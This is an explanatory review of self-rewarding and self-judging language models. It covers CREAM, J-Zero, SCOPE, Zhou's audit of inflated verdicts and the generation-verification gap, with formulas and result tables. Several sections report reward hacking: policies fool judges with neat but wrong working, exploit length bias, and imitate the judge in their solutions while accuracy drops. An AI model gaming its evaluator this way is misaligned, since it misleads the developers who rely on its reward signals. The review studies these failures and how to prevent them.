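The method called CREAM checks each ranking against the previous round's model. Suppose a model writes five answers, which can be paired in ten ways, and the current and previous models agree on the order of eight of the ten pairs. The consistency rate C is then 0.8. If d is how strongly the model prefers the chosen answer, the training loss is

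−C log σ(d) − (1 − C) log σ(−d)

This is smallest when σ(d) = C, so the model learns to be 80% confident in its label, whereas ordinary DPO would keep pushing its confidence towards 100%.

The table shows average accuracy on five tests with known answers.

| Round | Llama 2, self-rewarding | Llama 2, CREAM | Llama 3, self-rewarding | Llama 3, CREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 49.4 | 49.4 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
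| 1 | 48.0 | 48.8 | 81.0 | 81.7 |
| 2 | 40.1 | 50.5 | 80.7 | 83.4 |

Self-rewarding barely changed Llama 3 and made Llama 2 much worse. With labels from an outside reward model and the tests' training answers instead, Llama 2 reached 59.4. This suggests that Llama 2 could learn from this kind of training and that the problem was its own labels.

CREAM prevented the collapse, but its gain for Llama 2 was only about a point. One reason may be that a consistent ranking can still be wrong, for instance if it always favours the longest answer. The algorithm also averages C over all instructions and applies the average to every pair, so it makes the model less confident about all the labels, not just the doubtful ones.

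Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found a different problem. As the model improves, its worst answers improve along with its best ones. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank ninefold over four rounds. The gradient of the DPO loss, which determines each update, is

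−β (1 − σ(r̂)) · (∇ log π(y⁺) − ∇ log π(y⁻))

where r̂ measures how far the model already favours the chosen answer y⁺ over the rejected answer y⁻. When the model represents the two answers in nearly the same way, the two terms in the last bracket almost cancel, and little is left to learn from.

The remedy keeps the chosen and rejected answers distinct by taking them from different stages of training. The rejected answer usually comes from the initial model. The chosen answer starts as the current model's best, and these pairs train a temporary "future" model. If the future model then writes a higher-scoring answer, it replaces the chosen one. The current model then trains on the improved pairs.

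Each round needs two training runs, so Wang, Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of this method with four of ordinary self-rewarding. Llama 3.1 reached a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval with this method, against 19.7% with self-rewarding. Using the initial model's answers as the rejected ones is close to constructing the label, because an untrained model can be expected to do worse. But the current model still scores all the answers, so its biases affect which ones become training data.

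The two explanations fit together fairly well. As the answers become more alike, the real difference between them shrinks and the judge's errors determine more of the labels. But a vanishing gradient alone would only stall training, and Llama 2 lost almost eight points in a single round, so the labels must be ranking worse answers above better ones.

### J-Zero's three roles

Chu and colleagues return to constructed labels in *J-Zero* and build new ones in every round. A challenger writes tasks, a solver answers them, and a judge scores the answers. The challenger and the solver, which is the policy here, start as copies of the same Qwen3 base model. The judge is a scalar reward model that had already learned from human-checked preferences. Each round has three stages:

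1. The challenger trains with GRPO for 5 steps. Its reward is one minus the solver's average score on a task, less a penalty for tasks that resemble others in the batch. A task on which the solver averages 0.3 earns up to 0.7, and one on which it averages 0.8 earns up to 0.2.
2. The challenger writes a larger pool of tasks, and the solver answers each one several times. The solver then trains for 15 steps on the tasks where its scores varied most, with the judge's score as its reward.
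3. The judge trains for 8 steps on pairs of answers to other tasks from the same challenger, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

The challenger can earn reward by posing impossible tasks, because the solver scores badly on them. The second stage selects tasks whose answers get varied scores, which should keep most impossible tasks out of the solver's training, since every answer to them should get a similarly low score. But this selection may also favour tasks that the judge scores erratically.

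The judge learns from equal numbers of two kinds of answer pairs. In the first kind, the solver and the challenger answer the same task, and the label marks the solver's answer as better. Both models began with the same ability, but only the solver has been trained to answer tasks.

The second kind of pair compares an answer the solver writes in a single attempt with one combined from its answers to subtasks. For example, one task asks for an itinerary for a week in Paris for a family from New York with children aged 8 and 10. The challenger divides it into five subtasks, covering transport, hotels, daily activities, restaurants and the layout of the itinerary. The solver handles each one separately, and the challenger combines the results. The combined answer is labelled as the better one. These pairs are meant to show the judge answers slightly better than the solver can currently produce,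 so that it can recognise such answers once the solver improves.

### Are J-Zero's labels right?

Chu and colleagues checked the labels by having Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers in both orders, excluding ties. For the first kind of pair, Claude's agreement with the labels fell from 87.9% in round one to about 66%, which they attribute to tasks so hard that neither model answers them well. For the second kind, agreement started at 21.1%, passed 50% in round four and eventually reached about 70 to 80%. Early on, the solver couldn't do the subtasks reliably, so combining its answers to them made the result worse.

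The judge's training signal was weak in the early rounds. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, only about 54.5% of the labels in round one matched Claude's verdict, barely better than chance. By the end, about 70% did. Chu and colleagues conclude that the judge always has a usable signal because one kind of pair is reliable early and the other late, but this overstates how reliable the early labels were.

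The bad labels may have done little harm because the judge was already accurate and each training round used only about 500 pairs. One improvement would be to leave out the decomposed answers until the solver can handle subtasks. The published comparisons remove one kind of pair for the whole run, so they don't test this.

The labels also depend indirectly on the judge. It doesn't score the pairs it learns from, but its scores have trained the solver. Suppose the judge overrates headings. The solver learns to add them and the challenger doesn't, so the judge learns from the first kind of label that the answer with headings is better. A combined answer to five subtasks will probably have more headings too.

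RM-Bench results provide some evidence against this for style in general. Over the ten rounds, the judge's accuracy on hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, rose from 85.1% to 89.9%. Its accuracy on easy comparisons fell slightly, from 97.4% to 96.7%. If the judge had come to favor elaborate answers more, the opposite should have happened. Its overall score rose from 92.6% to 94.0%, with the largest gain in chat.

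### Does a co-trained judge beat a frozen one?

The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy. Checkable tasks include mathematics, exam questions and precise instructions. R-Zero and G-Zero are earlier systems in which models also train on tasks they write themselves. R-Zero bases its reward on majority answers, and G-Zero builds preference pairs from hints, without a judge.

| System | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
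|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero, frozen 8B judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero, first kind of pair only | 53.2 | 18.7 |
| J-Zero, second kind of pair only | 53.7 | 19.6 |
| J-Zero, both kinds | 54.4 | 20.8 |
| J-Zero, frozen 3B judge | 52.1 | 19.6 |
| J-Zero, co-trained 3B judge | 52.6 | 22.3 |

Freezing J-Zero's 8-billion-parameter judge lowered scores by 1.66 points on checkable tasks and 4.44 on open-ended ones. The frozen-judge version kept pace with the full system for three rounds and then levelled off, while the full system improved through all ten. R-Zero and G-Zero both peaked in round two, but that is little evidence about the effect of freezing a judge, because neither system has one. J-Zero also had the advantage of a reward model trained on millions of preferences, and it beat both systems even with that model frozen.

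Chu and colleagues attribute the levelling-off to a ceiling on the answer quality the frozen judge can recognise. Once the solver reaches that ceiling, the judge's scores no longer separate good answers from bad ones. The smaller judge's results don't fit this explanation well. The frozen 3-billion-parameter judge should have the lower ceiling, yet its solver scored 3.2 points higher on open-ended tasks than the solver with the frozen 8-billion-parameter judge.

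So either a judge's size is a poor predictor of how well it trains a policy, or results vary a lot from run to run. If they vary a lot, some of the 4.44-point gain could be luck. But co-training helped on both kinds of task at both judge sizes, which is better evidence than any single gap.

The open-ended scores are less certain than the checkable ones because language models produced them. Qwen3.6-27B graded AlpacaEval and part of another benchmark, and Gemma-4-31B graded the creative writing. AlpacaEval accounts for about two-thirds of J-Zero's open-ended gain over the base model. A Qwen grader might give a Qwen policy higher scores, but most of the systems in the comparison would share that advantage.

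The gains also shrank when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct served as challenger and solver, to 1.9 points on checkable tasks and 0.4 on open-ended ones. That model had already learned to follow instructions, while the Qwen3 base models had not, so part of Qwen3's larger gains may have come from learning basic instruction-following through J-Zero. Chu and colleagues tested no policy above 8 billion parameters and no judge that writes out its reasoning, so it is unknown whether the same pairs could keep a self-taught judge up to date.

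### Keeping the judge fixed

*SCOPE* also trains a challenger and a solver together, but its judge is a frozen copy of the starting model. The challenger writes a task based on a Wikipedia article. To make judging easier than answering, *SCOPE* has the judge write a rubric from the same article, while the solver sees only the task and has to search for what it needs.

With this arrangement, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3's average score on eight open-ended benchmarks rose from 37.7 to 39.7, 41.9 and then 43.1 over three rounds. Two other models of similar size also improved in every round. These results show that a judge can stay useful for three rounds without being stronger than the model it grades, at least when it has a document to check against. They are consistent with J-Zero's results, since its frozen judge also did well for three rounds.

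The challenger did have to keep learning. When the researchers froze it after round one, the final score was 40.5. The tasks became too easy for the solver, and its average rubric score during training rose to 0.71. That average stayed near 0.5 when the challenger kept training.

The frozen judge favoured longer answers, and the solver learned to exploit this. SCOPE therefore multiplies the rubric score by a factor that stays at 1 up to a soft length limit and then falls smoothly almost to zero. Without this penalty, the solver shortened its hidden reasoning to make room for longer visible answers, and its benchmark average fell to 32.8, below where it had started. Similarly, without checks that each task was specific and related to its article, the challenger drifted towards generic tasks, and the average fell to 37.4.

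Both failures appeared only in round three. Through round two, the runs without these safeguards looked much like the full system, so a developer who stopped there would have missed the failures.

Meta-Rewarding needed length control even though its judge changed every round, so SCOPE's frozen judge doesn't explain why SCOPE needs a length penalty. J-Zero's solver has no such penalty in its reward, most likely because its judge was already hard to fool with style, as the judge's score of 85.1% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons suggests.

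A bigger frozen judge would have helped SCOPE very little. Models of 4 to 32 billion parameters all averaged between 41.5 and 42.2 when they only graded answers against an existing rubric. Model size mattered more for writing the rubric. A 4-billion-parameter writer lowered the average by 2.8 points, often because it left out the article's specific facts and produced criteria that any answer on the topic could meet. But going from 8 to 32 billion parameters added only half a point.

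## Do models trained on their own verdicts become more correct?

Self-rewarding models won more comparisons on AlpacaEval after training on their own scores. But a language model picks the winners on AlpacaEval, so some of the gain could come from answers that only look better. Mathematics allows a stricter test, because a program can compare each final answer with a reference answer. In the July 2026 preprint *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou ran this test on a model that trained on its own verdicts. The verdicts became much more favourable, but the answers were no more accurate.

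### An audit with hidden gold answers

Zhou used Qwen3-4B and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 problems.
2. The same model, now prompted to act as judge, reads a problem and one answer with its working, and scores the answer between 0 and 1. It never sees the gold answer. A score of at least 0.5 counts as acceptance.
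3. DPO trains the model to prefer an answer it accepted to one it rejected for the same problem.

After two rounds of training, Zhou tested the model on 1,319 other problems. The judge accepted 72% of the answers before training and 94% afterwards, averaged over three runs. The share that matched the gold answer was 20.9% before and 20.2% after. Five rounds of training gave a similar result on a smaller test.

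The wrong answers the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it had accepted before. They were neatly laid out and contained faulty arithmetic.

### How big can the gap get?

Let a be the policy's accuracy. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of right answers it rejects. The judge then accepts a share

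p = a(1 − FNR) + (1 − a) · FPR

of all answers. Subtracting a gives the gap between acceptance and accuracy:

p − a = (1 − a) · FPR − a · FNR

Before training, 209 of every 1,000 answers would be right and 791 wrong. The judge accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers (515) and 96.4% of the right ones (201). It would therefore accept 716 answers when only 209 were right, a gap of about 51 percentage points. In the most conservative of the three runs, training raised the false-positive rate from 65.1% to 90.6%. Accuracy stayed at about 20%, so the gap widened to 72 points. Over the three runs, the gap averaged 73.5 points.

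The gap can't exceed 1 − a, because a judge can't accept more than 100% of the answers. This bound follows from the definitions, so no experiment could contradict it, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. How close training brings the gap to the bound is an empirical finding. The table gives percentages, with gaps in percentage points.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
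|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, reasoning suppressed | 20.9 | 79.1 | 73.5 | 90.6 |
| 8B model, reasoning suppressed | 32.0 | 68.0 | 62.0 | 93.0 |
| 4B model, full reasoning | 83.6 | 16.4 | 8.6 | 54.0 |
| 4B model, TruthfulQA | 89.3 | 10.7 | −4.1 | – |

Zhou deliberately kept the policy's accuracy low by turning off Qwen3's usual thinking and requiring it to return its final answer and working in a fixed format. This setup is unsuited to getting good mathematics from Qwen3, so the 73.5-point gap shows what can happen when a policy is usually wrong and shouldn't be read as typical for school mathematics.

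With full reasoning, the gap was just 8.6 points, because only about one answer in six was wrong. The judge still accepted over half of those wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the gap was slightly negative because the judge wrongly rejected more answers than it wrongly accepted.

Inflation also varied from run to run. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three runs, acceptance rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while accuracy stayed at around 24%. The other two runs showed no inflation.

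A model can have low accuracy even when it reasons freely. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 that did so on recent programming problems solved 30% of them, and before any training it accepted 44.5% of its own wrong programs when judging them. Zhou then had it write 16 programs per problem and choose the one it rated best. Compared with taking a single program, this widened the gap from 20 to 59 points, while the share that passed the tests rose from 27% to 29%.

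### Would a different reward or judge have helped?

Zhou repeated the training with the same data and algorithm but rewarded exact matches with the gold answer. Accuracy rose by three points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy changed by less than one point. In the matching comparison, training on the judge's verdicts raised acceptance by 14 points and left accuracy flat, so the verdicts caused the inflation. But three points is a small gain for perfect labels, so this short training could evidently teach the model little mathematics whatever the reward. The flat accuracy is therefore weaker evidence against training on verdicts than the rise in acceptance is.

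After training, judges that the policy had never trained against also accepted more of the wrong answers. The acceptance rate rose from 48% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B, and from 57% to 77% for Qwen3-14B.

Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously accepted 55% of wrong answers in the most conservative run and 65% on average. If their errors had been independent, the figure for the conservative run would have been 47% (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918). The judges tended to accept the same wrong answers, so adding judges gave little protection. When their unanimous verdict was used as the training reward, the share of the policy's wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A 14-billion-parameter judge left out of the reward accepted 85%, up from 56%.

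These judges were weak to begin with, perhaps partly because of the prompt. It instructs the judge to solve the problem independently, but it also requires a short structured reply with the score before the explanation, so the judge probably chose a score before writing any reasoning.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou first tried a prompt that told the judge to work out the answer itself and reject the candidate answer if uncertain. The judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate, which remained in view, and counted an acceptance only if the two answers matched. The share of wrong answers accepted fell to 1.2%.

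In the train problem from earlier, a judge that has worked out the answer as 12:15 has to reject a candidate that ends in 12:05, however fluent the candidate's reasoning. It can accept 12:05 only if it makes the same mistake, so the judge's ability to solve the problem limits its false positives.

The 1.2% figure comes from a test with only 128 problems, and represents about one accepted wrong answer. A larger test supports it. When Zhou hid the candidate answer until the judge had solved the problem, the judge accepted 1.0–1.2% of more than 1,000 wrong answers and 97% of the right ones.

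Zhou concludes that the shown answer had anchored the judge, pulling the judge's own solution towards it. This is plausible and fits Zheng and colleagues' test of GPT-4 on ten math questions, where solving the problem separately worked best. But hiding the answer may not be the only reason the judge improved, because it could also reason for longer. In the Gemma experiments, the ordinary judge could write 256 tokens, while the model that solved problems blind had 2,048 and its reasoning turned on. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems as a blind judge but only 21% as a policy with its reasoning suppressed, so reasoning clearly matters a lot here. Letting the ordinary judge reason as much as the blind one would separate the two effects.

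When the blind judge's verdict served as the training reward, the false-positive rate remained at zero across about 380 wrong answers. Using this reward stopped the model from learning to fool its judge, but the model's accuracy in mathematics again stayed flat.

The remedy also needs a judge that can solve the task. On the programming problems, the gap fell from 38 to 23 points when an 8-billion-parameter judge wrote its own solution before choosing among 16 programs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points. The remedy also requires a final answer that a program or a judge can match, which a travel blog post doesn't have.

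### Policies that write out their solutions

Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, let the policies write out their working, which removed one artificial feature of Zhou's experiment. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on GSM8K against separate, frozen judges. Each judge was given the problem and the solution and asked whether the final answer was correct. It wrote no reasoning, and the reward depended on how much more likely it was to answer "Yes" than "No".

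The table shows some of the results after 150 steps, in percent. The last two rows use the gold answer as the reward.

| Source of reward | Policy | Accuracy | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 33 → 9 | 68 → 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 33 → 25 | 57 → 91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 33 → 33 | 47 → 58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 61 → 43 | 78 → 99 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 61 → 59 | 69 → 90 |
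| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 61 → 61 | 66 → 78 |
| Gold answers | 0.5B | 33 → 32 | – |
| Gold answers | 1.5B | 61 → 65 | – |

Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, average accuracy never rose by more than four points at any stage of training. Weak judges noticeably lowered accuracy, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge just failed to raise it. When trained with gold answers, the larger policy gained 5.4 points on a bigger test of 500 problems, so the judges caused its earlier lack of progress. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with gold answers.

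The strongest judge accepted an answer with an addition error. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly works out 5, 8 and 28 but adds them up to 31 instead of 41, and the judge gives the answer a score of 0.82 out of 1.

Within each model family, the larger judge was harder to fool, but size was a poor guide across families. By the end of training, the policy had raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge's false-positive rate by 37% of the distance between its initial value and 100%. For an OLMo-2 judge of the same size, the figure was 85%.

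### When self-assigned rewards do raise accuracy

Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) reported in *RLSR*, a year before Zhou's audit, that models could improve by reinforcement learning on their own judgments, with results comparable to training on a formal check. Their tasks were Countdown, a puzzle of combining given numbers to reach a target, and calculus integration problems. After training on its own rewards, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored high enough to qualify for MIT's Integration Bee, a student competition.

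The choice of tasks explains much of the difference. Finding a way to make 24 from 3, 5 and 9 takes some searching, but anyone can check that 3 × 5 + 9 works. Likewise, a judge can check an integral by differentiating it, which is usually much easier than finding it. The bookshop question has no such shortcut, because the judge has to redo the sum to check the total.

The judge in *RLSR* also saw only the final answer, so the policy couldn't sway it with fluent but faulty working, as the policy in Zhou's experiment could. Even so, the policy learned to exploit three of the four judging prompts tried on Countdown. It didn't learn to exploit the most explicit prompt, which gave a gain of about 20%. Identifying the reliable prompt requires comparing verdicts with true results, so this success still depended on an outside check, though not in the training loop. Simonds and colleagues also found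 that deceptive formatting and misleading calculations easily tricked small judges, but not GPT-4o.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. A model's existing knowledge limits what it can gain from rewards based on its own probabilities, whereas running code or using another outside check can supply information the model lacks.

Still, a reward without an outside check can raise accuracy for a while. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on hard competition-style mathematics. The reward came from a frozen, weaker model, Flash Lite, which reasoned before giving its verdict. The trained model's accuracy started slightly below the judge's 66.7% and rose to 72.6%, compared with 77.3% when it trained on gold answers. Then its accuracy fell while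 its reward kept rising. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks that imitated the judge or another participant.

A developer without gold answers would see only the rising reward and wouldn't know when to stop training. Kenton and colleagues got a more lasting gain by adding a critic, played by the same policy, which earned reward when the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. They had to limit the length of the critic's arguments because in early trials it won by writing long ones.

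*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports the same rise and fall when a model is rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer. Accuracy rose at first, but prolonged training ended in sudden collapse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, describes a case in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

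Suppose four of 16 attempts at the train problem say 12:05, one gives the correct 12:15, and the other 11 give 11 different wrong times. The most common answer is wrong, but those 11 attempts still correctly get no reward. As training makes 12:05 more common, fewer wrong answers differ from it, so more of the rewards are wrong. In one run covered by the review, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

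### What would carry over to a self-taught judge?

Zhou and Haosen Wang both prompted existing models to act as judges without training them to judge, so they didn't measure the false-positive rates of self-taught judges. Training on contrasting pairs of answers might lower those rates considerably. Self-taught judges also usually write their reasoning before the verdict.

The formula applies to any judge that accepts or rejects single answers. A judge that compares two answers has a related problem, because it has to pick a winner even when both are wrong. If a policy is right 20% of the time, both answers will be wrong in at least 64% of its pairs on average. Training on the verdicts for those pairs teaches the policy to produce the kinds of wrong answers the judge picks.

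EvalPlanner comes closest to Zhou's remedy when its plan includes a solution. However, it writes that plan with access to both answers, and no program checks that its verdict follows from its solution.

Another weakness of most self-taught judges is that they train on fixed pairs. *LM as RM* reports large gains from using a reasoning language model as the reward model, but finds that, to succeed, the judge must be larger than the policy and must train on the policy's own outputs. The judges trained on Mixtral's answers don't meet the second condition.

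## Can a model learn to judge answers to problems it cannot solve?

Zhou's blind judge rejected nearly every wrong answer because it could solve the problems itself. That stops working once a policy answers questions the judge cannot solve. The judge then has to recognise a good answer without being able to produce one. Self-training might teach this skill, or it might only make the judge more consistent at what it can already do.

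### Why it might work

Some answers are easier to check than to find. Someone who can't finish a hard Sudoku can still check a completed grid by making sure no row, column or box repeats a number.

Constructed labels can also be correct on problems the judge gets wrong. A model that differentiates x² sin x to get 2x sin x + x² cos x can pose the result as an integration problem with a known answer, even if it would have failed to solve that problem itself. Similarly, if a program changes "less than" to "greater than" in a correct textbook proof, at a step the argument needs, the altered proof is worse than the original even if the judge can't follow either version.

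A model can often produce a better answer by working on each part of a task separately. Suppose a task has five parts, and the model gets each part right 80% of the time when it answers them all at once, but 95% of the time when it answers them separately. If the parts are independent, its chance of a fully correct answer rises from 33% to 77%. Chu and colleagues label answers combined in this way as the better half of some of J-Zero's training pairs, although those labels were mostly wrong in the early rounds.

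### Why it might not

A correct label doesn't include the reason one answer is better. A judge that can't follow either proof has to guess, and half of its guesses will match the label. The filter then retains the reasoning behind those matching guesses, even though it has nothing to do with the altered step. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, because it can only strengthen sound reasoning that the judge already produces sometimes. GRPO had much the same limit in Chaudhry's counting experiment.

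The pairs a model builds may also leave out the errors it can't detect. A model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia won't plant "Sydney" as a mistake. It will use "Sydney" in the answer that is supposed to be better, and may even plant "Canberra" as the error. Altering the instructions doesn't solve this, because both answers can contain the same false claim.

A program can create errors by changing text at random, even when the correct answer is unknown. But these errors may be much easier to spot than natural ones, as the planted Sudoku errors were.

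### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model's answers improve when the model filters them itself. Their measure, the generation-verification gap, is

gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

where f is the model that writes the answers, g is the model that checks them, and J is accuracy averaged over questions. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model.

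Suppose a model tries the train problem 128 times and gets the right arrival time in 40 attempts, or 31%. It then checks its answers and accepts 30 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones. Half of the accepted answers are right, so the gap is 19 percentage points. If it had accepted 66 of the 88 wrong answers, its acceptance rate would have been 75% for both right and wrong answers, and the gap would have been zero. The gap on a question is positive only if the model accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones.

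Song and colleagues tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, using 128 answers per question and checking each answer once. In mathematics, Llama 2 7B and the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen models had a zero or negative gap with nearly every checking method, even though they solved a fair number of problems. However, another table in the paper lists a gap of 3.4 points for the smallest Qwen2 model with one checking method.

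Larger models gained more from checking, at least when they wrote out reasoning before giving a score. The relative gap, the share of the possible improvement that checking achieves, rose steadily with the computing used to train the model. In the train example, checking gains 19 of the 69 points between 31% and 100%, so the relative gap is 27%.

The table shows Qwen2's results on trivia questions and 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles. Accuracy is in percent and gaps are in percentage points.

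| Qwen2 size | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7B | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72B | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

Checking its own answers barely helps a model of any size with trivia. The model either has learned who won a particular election or hasn't, and rereading its answer adds little. The Sudoku results are more surprising. A grid is easier to check than to solve, yet the smaller models gained nothing from checking, while the largest nearly tripled its accuracy. An easier check therefore helps only if the model can carry it out correctly. Song and colleagues suspect that most models' training text contains plenty of checked mathematics but very few checked Sudoku grids.

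Models also checked each other's answers. The gap grew with the checker's capability and shrank as the model writing the answers got stronger, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. A weaker checker did not reliably produce a positive gap.

Repeating the process helped less each time. When Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters trained on their own accepted answers to school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every model size. The 7-billion-parameter model's answers also became less varied. With a few attempts per question, it solved more questions at least once than before training, but with many attempts it solved fewer. Song and colleagues suggest that the model fails to recognise rare correct answers, so training removes them.

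All of these results support the sceptics, but none of the checkers trained on pairs with constructed labels. They learned from their own accepted solutions or from a few examples in the prompt. The results therefore show only roughly how well a self-taught judge would perform before such training, and how much the training could improve it remains untested here.

### Sharpening

A model can't learn new facts about the world from its own output, so why does self-training help at all? Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that models often rate good answers highly but have trouble producing them. Training on the answers with the highest ratings makes the model write such answers directly. They call this sharpening. In its simplest form, the rating is the model's own probability for the complete answer:

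r(y | x) = log π(y | x)

and the aim is a model that, for each question x, writes the answer y with the highest r.

The difference between a likely first step and a likely complete answer is easiest to see in an example. The train leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 2 hours 35 minutes. Suppose a model's solutions have these probabilities:

| Method | Final answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Add 2 hours, then 35 minutes | 12:05 | 24% |
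| Add 2 hours, then 35 minutes | 12:15 | 18% |
| Add 2 hours, then 35 minutes | 11:15 | 18% |
| Add 3 hours, then subtract 25 minutes | 12:15 | 36% |
| Add 3 hours, then subtract 25 minutes | 12:05 | 4% |

A model that always takes the most likely next step will add 2 hours, because that method has a total probability of 60%, and will reach the wrong answer, 12:05. But the most likely complete solution adds 3 hours, subtracts 25 minutes and reaches the correct answer, 12:15. If the model writes eight solutions and keeps the most likely one, it will keep this solution 97% of the time. Fine-tuning on solutions selected this way teaches the model to write this solution on its first attempt.

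Huang, Block and colleagues tested the selection step on seven models and six tasks. Picking the most likely of 50 answers often worked better than building one answer from the most likely word at each step. For one small model, Phi-3.5-Mini, correct solutions to competition mathematics problems had noticeably higher probabilities than incorrect ones.

Sharpening can also make a model worse. If the most likely complete solution had ended in 12:05, training would have made the model reliably wrong. Sharpening also requires the model to produce right solutions often enough to find them, which Huang, Block and colleagues call coverage. A model that writes the right solution once in a million attempts is unlikely to find it in 50. They prove that fine-tuning on selected answers works when the starting model has enough coverage, and that reinforcement learning can get around the requirement if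 it deliberately explores unusual answers. Exploration doesn't correct bad ratings, though, because it only finds answers that the model rates highly.

This account fits much of what happens to self-taught judges. The seed model reasons soundly about many pairs some of the time, and training makes it do so more often. The account also explains how the Safety score could rise without any safety pairs. But a constructed label can contradict the judge's own rating, which the simplest form of sharpening doesn't allow for. When the label is right, training can weaken a mistaken belief instead of reinforcing it. We can't tell from the theory how far this can go.

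### Grading a question the judge gets wrong

*No Free Labels* (2025) found that a judge's ability to answer a question significantly affects how well its verdicts on that question agree with human ones. To test this, the researchers corrected the wrong reference answers in MT-Bench and had experts write references for 160 new mathematics and reasoning questions about business and finance.

A human-written reference answer helps because the judge then has to compare two answers instead of solving the problem. DeepSeek-GRM is far more accurate when given reference answers, which suggests that comparing is much easier. However, the reference has to be correct, and writing it requires the expert labour that self-training was supposed to avoid.

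Without a reference, the judge can write one. Zhou derives a limit on how often such a judge will accept a wrong answer. Suppose the judge works out its own answer independently of the policy's and accepts only an exact match. It can then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − solving accuracy

where solving accuracy is the judge's accuracy on problems the policy got wrong. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the school mathematics problems, which puts the limit at about 7%. Its actual rate as a blind judge was around 1%, because two wrong solutions rarely end in the same number.

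The limit also tests whether a judge reaches its own answer independently. With only a prompt telling it to work out the answer itself, Qwen3-4B had a false-positive rate ten times the limit, so the answers it was judging must have influenced its own.

Zhou warns that the limit gets looser when the judge and the policy tend to make the same mistakes. A high solving accuracy is therefore least reassuring when the policy is good. The 93% figure covers all the problems, and Zhou's policy got 79% of them wrong. Even if all the judge's failures fell on those problems, the limit would rise only from 7% to about 9%. But if the policy got only 10% of the problems wrong, those would probably be the hardest ones. If all the judge's failures fell there, it would fail on 70% of them, and a limit of 70% is hardly any protection.

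A judge must also accept right answers, and one that insists on an exact match will reject a right answer whenever it can't find that answer itself. If it solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, it will accept the right answer 10% of the time. The policy can still learn from this, provided the judge arrives at each particular wrong answer less often. But if the judge never solves the problem, the right answer never earns a reward, so this method can't take a policy beyond the problems its judge solves at least occasionally.

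A judge from another model family may avoid some of the mistakes that a model shares with itself as judge. Zhou cites *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, in which Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found that models checked answers from a different family more reliably than their own. In Zhou's own tests on programming problems, however, a judge from a different family wasn't always better at rejecting wrong programs. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 accepted 44.5% of its own wrong programs, while the much larger Gemma-3-12B accepted 60.0% of them. Those two judges and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 all accepted the same 16.4% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times the share expected if their errors were independent.

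### How many human labels can a weaker judge save?

Developers often want to use a judge to measure a new model that may be better than the judge. In the worst case, the judge ranks models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets all of those right and another 5%, for a total of 85%. Model B gets all of those right and another 15%, for a total of 95%. If the judge's answers serve as the answer key, each model loses credit where it is right and the judge is wrong, and gains credit where both are wrong. Model A then scores 95% and model B 85%.

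*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) uses a general version of this example to show why a weaker judge needs correcting. In a real case, using Llama-3-70B's answers as the answer key for MMLU's exam questions badly distorted the ranking of the ten best models, even though 79% of those answers were correct.

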